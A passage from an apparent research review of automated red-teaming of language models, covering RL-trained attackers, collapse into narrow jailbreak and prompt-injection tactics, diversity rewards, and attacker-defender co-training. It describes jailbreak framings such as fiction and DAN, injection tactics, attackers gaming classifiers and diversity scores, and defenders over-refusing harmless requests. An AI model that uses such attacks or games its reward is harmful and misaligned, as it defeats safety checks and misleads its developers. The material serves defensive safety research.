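| Reinforcement learning, $\alpha=0.3$ | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
| People | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

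With the weakest penalty, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". They were mostly about what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. The untrained attacker had also found this weakness, along with many others, such as those exposed by questions about stealing or a day without rules. Reinforcement learning led the attacker to exploit mostly this one.

The strongest penalty restored most of the variety but cut the success rate by two-thirds. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.3 to 0.4 increases the penalty relative to the reward by only about 55%. Such a large effect from a small change would be expected if the best policy depends exponentially on the ratio of reward to penalty.

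Reinforcement learning may not have been the best way to reach that compromise. Perez and colleagues also tried an attacker with seven billion parameters and no further training. They showed it five earlier questions at a time, chosen mostly from the successful ones, and asked for another. It drew offensive replies 13.4% of the time with a self-BLEU of only 33.7. Some of that variety came from the smaller model, which repeated itself less from the start. However, 36% of its questions were offensive, compared with 13.5% for the large attacker at $\alpha=0.4$.

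### Taking the diversity reward away

In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained a small model, GPT-2-large, as the attacker. They rewarded it when a classifier labeled the target's output harmful, and also when the prompts in a batch differed from one another. They measured this difference as the distance between the prompts' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each prompt's content.

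When the attacker was trained with both rewards, 31% of the outputs of GPT-2-xl, the first target, were toxic, compared with under 1% without adversarial prompts. When Casper and colleagues removed the diversity reward, the attacker collapsed to prompts made almost entirely of the words "would" and "you", and none of them produced toxic text. In a second experiment, the attacker tried to make a version of GPT-3 state falsehoods. Without the diversity reward, it wrote the same prompt in 61 of 100 samples.

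The second collapse looks like the narrowing that theory predicts, but the first doesn't, because an attacker that settles on its best attack should at least succeed. One possible explanation is that variety also helps an attacker find its first successes, and it has little to learn from until then.

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the diversity reward didn't fully prevent narrowing. They trained two attackers against GPT-3 with the full reward. In the published samples, one repeatedly produced text about Republicans accusing their opponents over Russia, and the other about Obama and Republican candidates. The two runs used the same method but narrowed to different topics, which is some reason to pool several attackers instead of training one for longer.

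The choice of judge also affected the results. When Casper and colleagues instead used a classifier trained on an existing set of true and false claims, it labelled 95% of the resulting outputs false, but most of them were violent or nonsensical text that made no claim. The attacker had found a weakness in the judge, which a diversity reward can't correct.

### Three ways to reward variety

OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes the usual trade-off, in which automated attackers often either repeat known strategies or produce new attacks that don't work. The main remedies differ in what they compare an attack with.

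A novelty reward compares each new attack with the attacker's own past output. The batch distance that Casper and colleagues used is a weak form, because an attacker could write the same varied batch every time and still collect the reward. The "curiosity" reward that Hong and colleagues proposed in 2024 is stronger because it penalises similarity to attacks from earlier batches, so the attacker earns less if it returns to an old kind of attack.

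Quality-diversity search compares an attack only with others of its kind. Developers draw up a grid, for example of types of harm against styles of attack, and the search keeps the best attack it has found for each cell. A mediocre attack can therefore survive if it is the first in its cell. The number of filled cells directly measures coverage, but only of the categories the developers included. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, note that a search of this kind by Samvelyan and colleagues finds varied attacks but needs more of this manual curation.

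Their own method first separates what an attack should achieve from how to achieve it. A language model writes thousands of goals, each with a yes-or-no question for checking whether the target's reply meets it. The attacker receives one goal at a time, so it can't earn the full reward by pursuing the same harm throughout. It makes several attempts at each goal, seeing its earlier attempts each time, and earns more reward for an attempt that differs from all of them.

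Two attacks on the same goal will resemble each other in topic however different their tactics are. Beutel and colleagues therefore remove the part of each embedding that the goals explain and compare what is left, which they call style. If $\phi_{\text{style}}(a)$ is the remaining part for attack $a$, the reward for the attempt $a_T$ is

$$R_{\text{div}}=1-\max_{t<T}\;\text{sim}\big(\phi_{\text{style}}(a_t),\,\phi_{\text{style}}(a_T)\big),$$

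where sim is the cosine similarity. Taking the maximum means that an attempt has to differ from its closest predecessor, so being unlike the average isn't enough.

They multiply this reward by the reward for success. Suppose one attack scores 0.9 for success and 0.1 for novelty, while another scores 0.5 for both. Adding the scores gives 1.0 in each case, but multiplying gives 0.09 for the first and 0.25 for the second, so the attacker can't make up for repetition with a higher success rate.

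Beutel and colleagues trained attackers about the size of GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 Turbo, three times with each method. The next table shows the results for attempts to elicit unsafe replies. The diversity scores come from embeddings, and higher scores mean more variety.

| Method | Overall diversity | Style diversity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Reward for success only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
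| Curiosity reward | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Generated goals | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| Goals and repeated attempts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| Goals, repeated attempts and style reward | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

Increasing variety lowered the success rate much less here than it had for Perez and colleagues. Compared with rewarding success alone, the full method raised style diversity nearly tenfold and lowered the success rate by 17 points. But the runs varied a lot: the curiosity reward's 69% has a standard error or deviation of 42 points, so at least one of its three attackers must have done badly.

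The generated goals contributed less than they appear to in the table. Attacks counted as successful if they triggered a moderation classifier, which they did about 80% to 90% of the time. Judged by whether the reply met the assigned goal, they succeeded 15% of the time with single attempts and 3% with repeated ones. Beutel and colleagues had averaged these two judgements in the reward, so an attacker could earn half the reward by triggering the classifier and ignoring the goal. This was the only place where they averaged scores instead of multiplying them, and the attackers gave up on meeting the goal.

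In a second task, prompt injection, an attack succeeded only if it met its goal. Attackers trained on generated goals reached success rates of 32% to 42%, compared with 2% without training, and kept an overall diversity of 0.20 or 0.21, compared with 0.23. The goals were mostly harmless, such as making the target mention a certain phrase, so the results show that the method can pursue many goals but are weaker evidence that it can elicit many kinds of harm.

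### How wording can satisfy a diversity score

All these scores also serve as rewards, so an attacker can learn to exploit them as it exploits a classifier. Beutel and colleagues found that their attacker could raise its diversity score by adding arbitrary text, so they penalized length. Attacks from the attacker trained with the curiosity reward had fairly high diversity scores but were "fairly uniform to the human eye".

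Self-BLEU and similar measures compare words, so a paraphrase counts as a new attack. Embeddings capture meaning, but much of an attack's meaning lies in details such as the account number or email address it mentions. Two injections that both pretend the user's task is finished may be far apart in the embedding space because one asks for a bank transfer and the other for a file. Removing the goals from the embedding, as Beutel and colleagues do, should help, but the style that remains includes tone, length and formatting as well as tactics.

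Training attackers on a diversity measure can also inflate their scores on it. In both tasks, the attackers rewarded for style diversity had the highest style diversity of any trained attacker. On unsafe replies, those rewarded for overall diversity had the highest overall diversity. Higher diversity on an independent measure would be better evidence that the attackers had learned more tactics.

### More prompt injections and a weaker defence

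One way to test how useful the attacks are is to train a model on them. In November 2026, Zorz reported on the security news site Help Net Security, in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, that agents trained on a larger collection of prompt injections were easier to hijack than agents trained on a smaller one.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the study behind this report, used two existing attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Both tools use GRPO and encourage some variety. Each tool trained an attacker for 250 steps against a frozen agent on 560 practice tasks, and the researchers kept every injection that worked. They did this with two models, a four-billion-parameter Qwen model and an eight-billion-parameter Llama model.

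On Qwen, PISmith broke 69% of the tasks at least once and collected 7,132 working injections. RL-Hammer broke 33% and collected 4,282, although it made twice as many attempts. The gap was smaller on Llama, where PISmith collected 1,783 injections and RL-Hammer collected 1,671.

He and colleagues then trained each model on each collection, either with reinforcement learning or by fine-tuning it to act as it would have without the injection. They tested the trained models on 40 tasks from a different benchmark, using three attacks that neither tool had produced. One was a fixed set of injections that imitate the formatting of a chat. The other two repeatedly rewrote an injection, for up to about 250 attempts per task, and one of these was a quality-diversity search. Such searches are strong tests, but He and colleagues consider them too slow to generate thousands of training examples.

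The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the most successful of the three attacks hijacked. The last column is for a third attack tool, which He and colleagues built themselves.

| Model and training | RL-Hammer's injections | PISmith's injections | PIPETTE's injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen, fine-tuning | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
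| Llama, fine-tuning | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's larger collection led to a weaker defence in three of the four comparisons. Only the first difference is large, and the others are one or two tasks. The 40 tasks are also unusually hard to defend, because the researchers chose ones on which simple injections had already hijacked the untrained Qwen agent.

Even the large difference has another possible explanation, which is that an agent that does less of what it reads will also obey fewer injections. After reinforcement learning, the Qwen agent trained on RL-Hammer's injections completed 55% of ordinary tasks with no attack present, while the one trained on PISmith's completed 61%, close to the original 62%. The drop was larger with fine-tuning, which reduced Llama's completion rate from 40% to about 16%. Llama's low hijacking rates after fine-tuning are therefore partly due to the agent often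 failing to do anything useful.

### Measuring repetition by strategy

He et al. suspected that PISmith had applied a few strategies to more tasks. They estimated how well the strategies in each collection could account for attacks from outside it, rather than counting duplicates or distinct attacks.

First, a language model read each successful injection and explained, without mentioning the particular task, how it diverted the agent. An injection that combined several tricks got several explanations. The researchers turned these into embeddings, the columns of a matrix $X$, and looked for 32 basic strategies, the columns of $D$, that could reproduce them:

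$$\min_{D,\Gamma}\;\tfrac12\|X-D\Gamma\|^2+\lambda\|\Gamma\|_1.$$

The first term penalises explanations that the strategies reproduce badly. The second pushes most entries in $\Gamma$ to zero, so each explanation uses only a few strategies. This technique is called sparse dictionary learning.

To score a new attack, the researchers found the five strategies in the dictionary that best matched it. A second language model rated from 1 to 5 how completely those five explained the attack, and the researchers rescaled the rating from 0 to 1. A reworded version of a known attack should score close to 1, and an attack that uses a new strategy close to 0.

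They rebuilt the dictionary after every 25 training steps, using everything the tool had found so far, and scored the unseen chat-formatting attacks against it. If the tool kept finding new strategies that those attacks also used, the score should have risen. RL-Hammer's score levelled off early, at about 0.20 on Qwen and 0.35 on Llama. PISmith's score stopped rising or fell after the first 50 steps.

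A fall in the score is odd for a growing collection, since adding injections can't remove the strategies already in it. He and colleagues suggest that repeated strategies came to dominate the first term of the equation, so variations on them filled the 32 places in the dictionary. The score therefore reflects how often strategies repeat as well as how varied they are, and it isn't a count of distinct attacks. It also depends on a single family of test attacks and on a language model's ratings, which nobody has checked against human ratings. The rating scale is also harsh, since an attack with 70% of its components covered gets at most a 2, which becomes 0.25.

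The safeguards against repetition in RL-Hammer and PISmith had the weakness already described. RL-Hammer's developers, cited by He and colleagues, reported that their attacker earned its diversity reward by changing capital letters or putting irrelevant text in front of the same attack. PISmith rewards randomness in the choice of words, but reduces that reward once attacks start to succeed, which is when an attacker begins to narrow its range of attacks.

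PIPETTE adds a reward for new strategies. A successful injection earns an extra $1-\text{ES}$, where ES is its score against the current dictionary. A failed one earns nothing extra, so the attacker gains nothing from strange text that doesn't work. The dictionary keeps strategies from earlier rounds, so the attacker can't collect the reward again by returning to an old one. On the unseen attacks, PIPETTE's collection reached about 0.60 on Qwen and 0.77 on Llama. It also produced the strongest defence in all four comparisons.

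PIPETTE's collections were the largest, with 8,299 injections on Qwen and 2,112 on Llama, so size alone doesn't explain the weaker defence in the agents trained on PISmith's attacks. Repetition is a plausible cause, but the study doesn't isolate it. The tools differed in more than their rewards. PIPETTE used twelve tasks per training step and the other two used four, so each task came up about three times as often with PIPETTE. He and colleagues tested removing parts of the defender's training, but always with injections collected using the strategy reward. They say they have not established that low coverage is the only cause. A cleaner experiment would run one tool with and without the strategy reward and train defenders on equal numbers of injections from each run.

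### What a high success rate says about coverage

A high attack success rate shows that the target has at least one serious weakness, but gives almost no information about how many it has. Beutel and colleagues scored each attacker on the best of its ten attempts at a goal. The attacker rewarded only for success and the one that also learned to vary its attempts both reached 100%, but the overall diversity of their attacks was 0.02 for the first and 0.15 for the second.

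He and colleagues measured the attack tools by the share of tasks broken. This prevents an attacker from earning a high rate by breaking one task repeatedly, but an attacker could still earn a high rate with a single strategy that works on every task.

An attacker's success rate becomes misleading when developers use the same attacker to check their repairs. Suppose a model has ten unrelated weaknesses, and attacks on each work half the time. An attacker that exploits only one weakness succeeds 50% of the time, and so does one that spreads its attempts evenly over all ten. If training the model on the first attacker's successful attacks repairs that one weakness, the first attacker's rate drops to zero, but the second's drops only to 45%. A developer who had only the first attacker would conclude that the model was safe. Retraining the attacker against the repaired model might expose some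 of the other nine weaknesses, if it still tries attacks on them often enough for some to succeed.

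## Experiments that train attacker and defender together

In theory, a defender that keeps learning pushes the attacker to vary its tactics, which might prevent adversary collapse without any reward for variety. Experimental results are mixed. Liu and colleagues found that attacks stayed varied, but Bullwinkel and colleagues found that they narrowed, and two studies from November 2026 suggest that the defender's training may only delay the narrowing.

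### Self-play with a single model

In Self-RedTeam, the self-play system that Liu and colleagues built, the model writes out its reasoning before each attack and each reply, and the other role never sees that reasoning. The judge is a classifier called WildGuard. The defender gains $h$ for a harmless reply and loses $h$ for a harmful one. It also gains $f$ for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses $f$ for doing the opposite. The attacker receives the same amounts with the signs reversed.

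Under these rewards, the harmless seed requests discourage blanket refusal. A defender that refuses everything earns $h+f$ on each harmful prompt and $h-f$ on each harmless one. If half the prompts are harmless, it averages $h$, while a defender that refuses only the harmful ones averages $h+f$. The attacker earns a separate reward for preserving the seed's intent, which keeps the mix of harmful and harmless prompts balanced.

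This worked for most of the models. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters answered 97% of harmless prompts that looked like attacks, compared with 99% before training. But a Llama model that trained without the private reasoning answered only 53%, down from 98%.

### What the equilibrium theorem guarantees

Liu and colleagues prove that if self-play reaches an equilibrium, the defender replies safely to every prompt. In their idealised game, an unsafe reply scores −1, a refusal scores 0, and other safe replies score 0 or more. The defender tries to raise the average score and the attacker tries to lower it.

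At equilibrium, the defender never gives an unsafe reply. If it gave one to some prompt, an attacker could send that prompt every time and force the average down to −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the average at equilibrium would also be −1. But the defender could then raise it to 0 by refusing everything, which contradicts the fact that neither side can gain by switching at an equilibrium.

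The proof assumes that training converges, which it often fails to do even in simple two-player games. It also assumes that the attacker could write any prompt, including the one that exposes the weakness. "Safe" means that the judge scores the reply as safe, so the guarantee depends on the judge's accuracy.

Another assumption is that the defender always gives the same reply to the same prompt. A defender that samples its replies could answer some prompt harmfully 30% of the time and score 1 otherwise, averaging 0.4. If other prompts gave a lower average, the attacker would have no reason to use this one, and the weakness could survive at equilibrium.

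The proof also assumes that the defender can refuse every prompt without losing reward, but in training it loses reward for refusing harmless ones. Liu and colleagues treat this penalty as a constraint that rules out defenders that refuse harmless prompts, and argue that the theorem still applies unchanged. But the constraint also rules out the defender that refuses everything, so the proof needs another fallback. A defender that refused every harmful prompt and safely answered every harmless one would work, but it can exist only if it can tell the two kinds apart.

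Even with all these assumptions, the theorem doesn't imply that attacks stay varied. If every attack fails, the attacker loses nothing by repeating one of them.

### How varied the attacks were

Liu and colleagues compared an attacker trained through self-play with one trained against a fixed defender. They sampled about 250 attacks from each near the end of 200 training steps, using the same seeds. GPT-4o then chose the main tactic of each attack from a list of 35. The attacker trained against the fixed defender used one tactic, placing the request in a detailed story, for 86.3% of its attacks. No tactic accounted for more than 30% of the self-play attacker's attacks.

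The self-play attacker still used fairly few tactics. Its three most common tactics made up 82% of its attacks, and its top five made up 99%. The effective number of tactics is the number of equally common tactics that would have the same entropy. It equals $2^H$, where $H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$ and $p_i$ is the share of attacks that use tactic $i$. It was 4.6 for the self-play attacker and 1.9 for the attacker with a fixed defender. For harmless seeds alone, the entropies imply a smaller gap, about 4.9 versus 3.3.

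An adapting defender was also not enough by itself to make the attacks varied. When Liu and colleagues ran self-play without the private reasoning, the attacks were less varied than in any other version they compared, including the one with a fixed defender. This is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that co-evolution, rather than any particular ingredient of training, produced the variety.

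### Safety after self-play

The next table shows percentage attack success rates on three tests. WildJailbreak and HarmBench contain disguised harmful requests. DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", contains prompts that tell a model to play a character without rules. The defender-only models trained on a fixed set of prompts. Both methods included some ordinary fine-tuning to preserve conversation quality.

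| Model and test | Original | Defender only | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, WildJailbreak | 86.4 | 56.6 | 48.9 |
| Qwen 7B, HarmBench | 27.8 | 15.9 | 16.1 |
| Qwen 7B, DAN | 39.0 | 21.4 | 22.2 |
| Qwen 14B, WildJailbreak | 74.2 | 50.5 | 37.2 |
| Qwen 14B, HarmBench | 13.1 | 8.4 | 6.4 |
| Qwen 14B, DAN | 21.7 | 10.4 | 10.6 |
| Llama 8B, WildJailbreak | 67.5 | 25.9 | 21.4 |
| Llama 8B, HarmBench | 25.9 | 13.7 | 14.4 |
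| Llama 8B, DAN | 54.0 | 23.0 | 23.9 |

Self-play made all three models much safer. Its advantage over defender-only training was clear on WildJailbreak but small or absent on the other two tests. The seeds for self-play came from the plain requests in the WildJailbreak dataset, so that test was also the closest to the training data.

Without the ordinary fine-tuning, self-play did better than defender-only training on DAN for the Qwen models (4% against 12% for the 14-billion-parameter model) but worse for Llama (25% against 20%). Both methods also did much worse on a test of general instruction-following when the fine-tuning was left out.

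This comparison can't show how much the variety of attacks mattered. The defender-only models trained only on the plain requests, while the self-play models also trained on rewritten ones and had 50% more training examples. Any advantage could have come from training on disguised requests, varied or not.

Attackers that adapt over several turns were also harder to stop. One such method, X-Teaming, succeeded on 88% of requests against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model before self-play and 80% after. The theorem doesn't cover these attacks because its game ends after one prompt and one reply.

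### Separate models and a different update

Sharing one set of parameters can weaken the attacker. In self-play, a Llama model refused to write the attack about 25% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for the Qwen models. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) also object in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that a model able to write harmful attacks when prompted will be unsafe as a defender. Their system, AdvGame, trains two separate models.

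They also argue against making the attacker's reward the exact opposite of the defender's. Such an attacker can win by getting the defender to write gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good way to decline. In AdvGame, the attacker wins if the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one, so it gains by making the defender mistake one kind of request for the other.

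Paulus and colleagues use a judge that compares pairs, because language models are better at comparing two replies than at scoring each one accurately. They update both models with DPO, which can learn from text that the current model didn't write. AdvGame therefore samples attacks and replies from running averages of each model's parameters, which change more slowly than the models. The researchers report that this makes training considerably more stable. GAN training on the ring of clusters improved in a similar way when the generator faced a discriminator that changed more slowly.

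### Co-training with GRPO

According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, earlier work on AdvGame found GRPO unstable for co-training. Their own system, AdvGRPO, uses it successfully. It updates one model for ten steps, then the other, and starts with an attacker already trained against a fixed model. Without that earlier training, the defender dominates, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering new ones. GPT-4.1 separately scores qualities such as the harmfulness of the reply and how well the attack follows its goal, and AdvGRPO normalises each score before combining them.

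Bullwinkel and colleagues tested removing the separate normalisation, removing the attacker's head start, and switching models after every step. Each version trained stably with all three random seeds, so none of these features alone can explain why GRPO worked here and not in the earlier project.

The attacker still settled on a narrow set of framings. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried to prevent this by controlling token entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. One method gave the attacker a bonus for higher entropy in the first five tokens of an attack, where it usually chooses its approach. The other, called OPEFO, rescaled the updates to individual tokens so that increases and decreases in entropy would cancel. They tested both on attackers trained against a fixed GPT-4.1, with these results:

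| Measure | No control | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final token entropy | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Distance between embeddings (higher is more varied) | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

Without entropy control, the attacker nearly always asked for help with a thriller or crime novel. OPEFO didn't change this strategy. With the entropy bonus, the attacker also mentioned documentaries, screenplays and training courses, but it still hid the request in a harmless creative or professional setting. A model can raise its token entropy by varying its wording, so it can earn the bonus without finding a new tactic. A slightly larger bonus made the attacks incoherent.

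These results show narrowing against a fixed target more clearly than narrowing during co-training. The attacker's head start came from training against a fixed target, so its tactics may already have narrowed before the defender began to adapt. Any that had become rare by then would have been hard to recover. AdvGRPO therefore shows that co-training doesn't reliably restore variety, but it is a weaker test of whether co-training preserves variety from the start.

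### A defender that remains weak on unfamiliar attacks

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared several defenders that started from the same seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table's first three columns give attack success rates. The last two show how often the defender answered harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, each on a separate test. All figures are percentages.

| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Answered, WildJailbreak | Answered, XSTest |
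|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18.8 | 85.9 | 39.3 | 99.2 | 95.6 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.6 | 98.4 | 82.8 |
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 94.4 | 81.2 |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1 | 31.7 | 25.7 | 95.6 | 95.6 |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7 | 21.2 | 24.0 | 88.8 | 93.6 |

Training against the larger attacker improved the AdvGRPO defender on HarmBench and WildJailbreak but hardly helped on DAN. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the attacker's narrow range of attacks may explain this, since a defender trained on requests for novels gets little practice with characters that have no rules. The larger attacker also made the defender refuse more of the harmless WildJailbreak requests.

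AdvGame did much better on DAN, but it answered fewer harmless requests on XSTest and differs from AdvGRPO in its reward, judge and update rule. Comparisons across papers are also unreliable. Self-RedTeam scores 36.6% on DAN in the same table, while Liu and colleagues report 22.2% for a Qwen model of the same size.

### Three runs that narrowed

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tried to reproduce this narrowing and track it over time. The attacker was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the defender was Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. The attacker received a reward of 1 if a classifier judged its attack successful and 0 otherwise. In each of 12 rounds, the attacker received two GRPO updates, and then the defender received one DPO update.

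After each attacker update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 requests that it didn't train on. Let $d_b(u)$ be the average distance between the embeddings of the attacks for request $b$ after $u$ updates. Diversity retention compares this distance with its value before training:

$$\text{ADR}(u)=\frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}.$$

A value of 1 means the attacks are as spread out as they were at the start, and 0.75 means they have lost a quarter of that spread.

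After 12 rounds, diversity in the three runs was 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. Meanwhile, the share of requests for which the first attack broke the original defender rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. Attacks can therefore become less diverse while succeeding more often. In two of the runs, diversity first rose, to 1.41 after one update and 1.66 after two, so a very short experiment could have led to the opposite conclusion.

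Across the three runs, the share of successful attacks that framed the request as fiction or a hypothetical also rose, from 14% in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. The range of tactics narrowed more in some runs than in others. At the end, this framing accounted for 79% of successes in one run but only 32% in another, where three other tactics remained common.

Part of the decline came from attack length. The average attack grew to between 1.2 and 2.1 times its original length, and longer attacks had more similar embeddings even before training. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, retention was 0.68 to 0.72, which is still well below 1 but less clearly below 0.75. The decision to stop came after all three runs had fallen below 0.75, so the final intervals also look somewhat more certain than they are.

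### A frozen defender for comparison

These runs had no frozen defender for comparison, so they couldn't show what co-training had changed. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), a follow-up, added that comparison and a co-trained pair whose attacker had half the learning rate. An iteration here is one attacker update. The success rates in the table are for attacks on the original defender.

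| Measure | Frozen defender | Co-training | Co-training, half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity retention at iteration 12 | 0.496 | 0.891 | 0.995 |
| Diversity retention at iteration 24 | 0.519 | 0.552 | 0.705 |
| Retention at iteration 24, adjusted for length | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| First iteration below 0.75 | 10 | 16 | 19 |
| Successful attacks at iteration 12 | 61% | 50% | 16% |
| Successful attacks at iteration 24 | 67% | 84% | 53% |

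At iteration 12, co-training seemed to have preserved most of the variety. By iteration 24, the difference from the frozen defender had almost disappeared. Tava concludes that defender updates delayed narrowing by about six iterations but didn't prevent it.

Halving the learning rate delayed it further, but partly because the attacker improved more slowly. When this attacker's success rate was between 40% and 60%, its attacks were less varied than the ordinary co-trained attacker's at the same success rate. Only a few checkpoints fell in that range, so this comparison is rough.

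### Where the narrowing starts

An attacker trained on its successes will tend to produce less varied attacks if the successful ones resemble each other more than attacks in general do. Tava checked this in the records of the three earlier runs. For each update, Tava divided the average distance between successful attacks on the same request by the average distance between all valid attacks on it. The ratio was below 1 in all 72 updates. In the three new runs, it stayed between 0.70 and 0.93.

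The follow-up considers six possible mechanisms. The table gives each one, what it would predict as the main cause, and the result.

| Mechanism | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The defender blocks attacks until few kinds still work | Less narrowing with a frozen defender | The attacker narrowed sooner with a frozen defender |
| Some attacks work better regardless of training | Attacks similar to earlier successes succeed more often, even with a frozen defender | They succeeded 10 to 15 points more often in every run |
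| Reward makes successful attacks more common | Successful attacks are narrower than the full set | They were, from the first update |
| Each update uses at most 512 attacks, which may be an unusual sample | The sample is less varied than the full set | Its variety was 98% to 101% of that of the full set |
| A few very large updates push the attacker into a narrow range | An attacker with only small updates stays varied | The attacker with half the learning rate still lost 30% of its spread |
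| The measure confuses length with similarity | Adjusting for length removes the decline | The adjustment raised retention by only 0.05 to 0.14 |

Tava considers a combination of the second and third mechanisms most likely. Some attacks succeed more often than others, and rewarding only success makes them more common. This fits the theory that a small advantage is enough to make attackers narrow their range of attacks. In iterations 7 to 12 of co-training, attacks with the most common four-word opening succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 21% for the rest. By the last four iterations, 83% to 88% of attacks used one opening. Late in training, however, the alternatives succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 62% for the common opening.

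The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Tava didn't test a reward for variety or measure whether an update made particular successful attacks more likely. In the earlier runs, a tactic's share of the successes barely predicted how much its use would grow in the next iteration. The advantage of some attacks could also come from the judge's preferences, since nobody checked the classifier's decisions by hand.

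Each condition had only one run, which matters most for the claim that co-training delays narrowing. The ordinary co-trained pair and the pair with the frozen defender had identical settings for the first two iterations, but their diversity already differed by 0.16. The three earlier co-trained runs had diversity of 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70 at iteration 12. Including them lowers the co-training average to 0.76 and shrinks the gap between co-training and the frozen defender from about 0.40 to 0.27. A delay is still plausible, but its size is uncertain.

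The defender also put little pressure on the attacker. Each of its updates took about 12 steps on at most 64 pairs from successful attacks and 32 from harmless requests. In later rounds it ranked the training pairs almost perfectly, yet 57% to 65% of the attacker's new attempts worked against it in the last four iterations, compared with 51% to 67% against the frozen defender. If the common tactic keeps working, training does little to move the attacker away from it, so this experiment can't show what effect a faster-learning defender would have.

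### Comparing the conflicting results

The three projects differ in almost every feature that could affect diversity:

| Feature | Self-RedTeam | AdvGRPO | Tava |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's reward | Harmful replies, wrongful refusals, preserving intent and following the format | Degree of harm and quality of the attack | Success only |
| Seed requests for the attacker | Harmful and harmless | Harmful | Harmful |
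| Parameters | Shared | Separate | Separate |
| Defender training | At every step | Ten steps at a time | About 12 steps after every two attacker updates |
| Length of training | 200 steps | Up to 500 steps | 24 attacker updates of up to 64 steps each |
| Main evidence on diversity | Tactic labels, embeddings and shared phrases | Sample attacks, embeddings and shared phrases, with a fixed target | Embeddings of attacks on the same request |
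| Number of runs | Three for the training curves | One per main setting, three per ablation | Three, then one per condition |

Harmless seeds give the Self-RedTeam attacker a second task that requires different tactics. An attack that disguises a harmful request may be useless for making an innocent one look suspicious. But the attacker trained against a fixed defender also had both kinds of seed, and its attacks still became less varied, so the seeds alone can't explain the difference.

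Sharing parameters between the attacker and defender might keep attacks diverse by preventing the attacker from drifting too far from a model that must also answer questions. Paulus and colleagues expect the opposite, since conflict between the two roles could make attacks less diverse. No experiment here changes only whether the roles share parameters. But self-play without private reasoning produced attacks with little variety, so sharing parameters isn't enough to keep them diverse.

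The length of training may also matter. If Tava had stopped at iteration 12, the results would have looked much like those of Liu and colleagues, with varied attacks from the co-trained attacker and narrow ones from the attacker facing a fixed defender. Self-play attacks might also narrow if training ran for longer than 200 steps. But steps aren't comparable across these projects because they use different batch sizes and learning rates, and the self-play attacks didn't become less varied during training.

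How well the defender keeps up with the attacker is a more convincing explanation for how much the attacks narrow. In Self-RedTeam, the attacker succeeded less often as the defender improved. In the experiments by Tava, the defender barely reduced the success of new attacks. If pressure from the defender keeps attacks varied, they should narrow more in Tava's experiments. AdvGRPO may be a counterexample because its defender did become safer during training, but its attacker may have narrowed beforehand.

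The measures can also disagree about the same attacks. In one of the runs Tava reanalysed, the mix of tactics became more even while attacks within each tactic became more alike. A count of tactics would therefore have shown more variety, but the embeddings would have shown less. A measure of shared three-word phrases hardly changed in any of the follow-up runs, although most attacks eventually began with the same four words. Scoring the attacks from all three projects with the same set of measures would settle part of the dispute.

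### Whether narrower attacks harm the defender

The evidence that attacks narrowed is much stronger than the evidence that this narrowing made a defender less safe. Both studies by Tava measured the attacker, but neither tested the defender's resistance to unfamiliar attacks. They did test whether the defender refused ordinary harmless requests, and these refusals rose by at most two in 56.

Paulus and colleagues point out that in an idealised game the defender has a separate problem to solve for each prompt. If it has solved them all, its best replies don't depend on which prompts the attacker prefers. A real defender uses the same parameters for all prompts and trains on only some of them. Narrow training data can therefore leave it unprepared for other attacks, but it might also learn a general skill from a single tactic, such as looking for the underlying request.

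AdvGRPO's weak result on DAN fits the first possibility, but Bullwinkel and colleagues only conjecture that the two are connected. AdvGRPO's defender still improved on DAN, from 39% to about 25%. Self-RedTeam's attacks were more varied, but they did not clearly solve the problem. With ordinary fine-tuning, its defenders did no better on DAN than defenders trained without an attacker.

Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't use checkpoints from after the attack reward levelled off, because further training could have fitted the defender to the attacker's few strategies. That would be selector overfitting, but they don't report how much worse the later checkpoints were. They suggest adding varied attacks from other sources to the defender's training, or training the attacker against several defenders, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red.

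The prompt-injection experiments with PIPETTE came closest to measuring the harm directly, but their attackers trained against frozen agents. A similar test of co-training would need attack sets with the same size and success rate that differ only in their number of tactics.

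## Reports from deployed systems

OpenAI and Anthropic run loops that search their products for weaknesses and repair the ones they find. Their published accounts include before-and-after results and some comparisons with human testers. Neither reports on a comparison model trained on randomly chosen attacks.

### Attack and repair in ChatGPT Atlas

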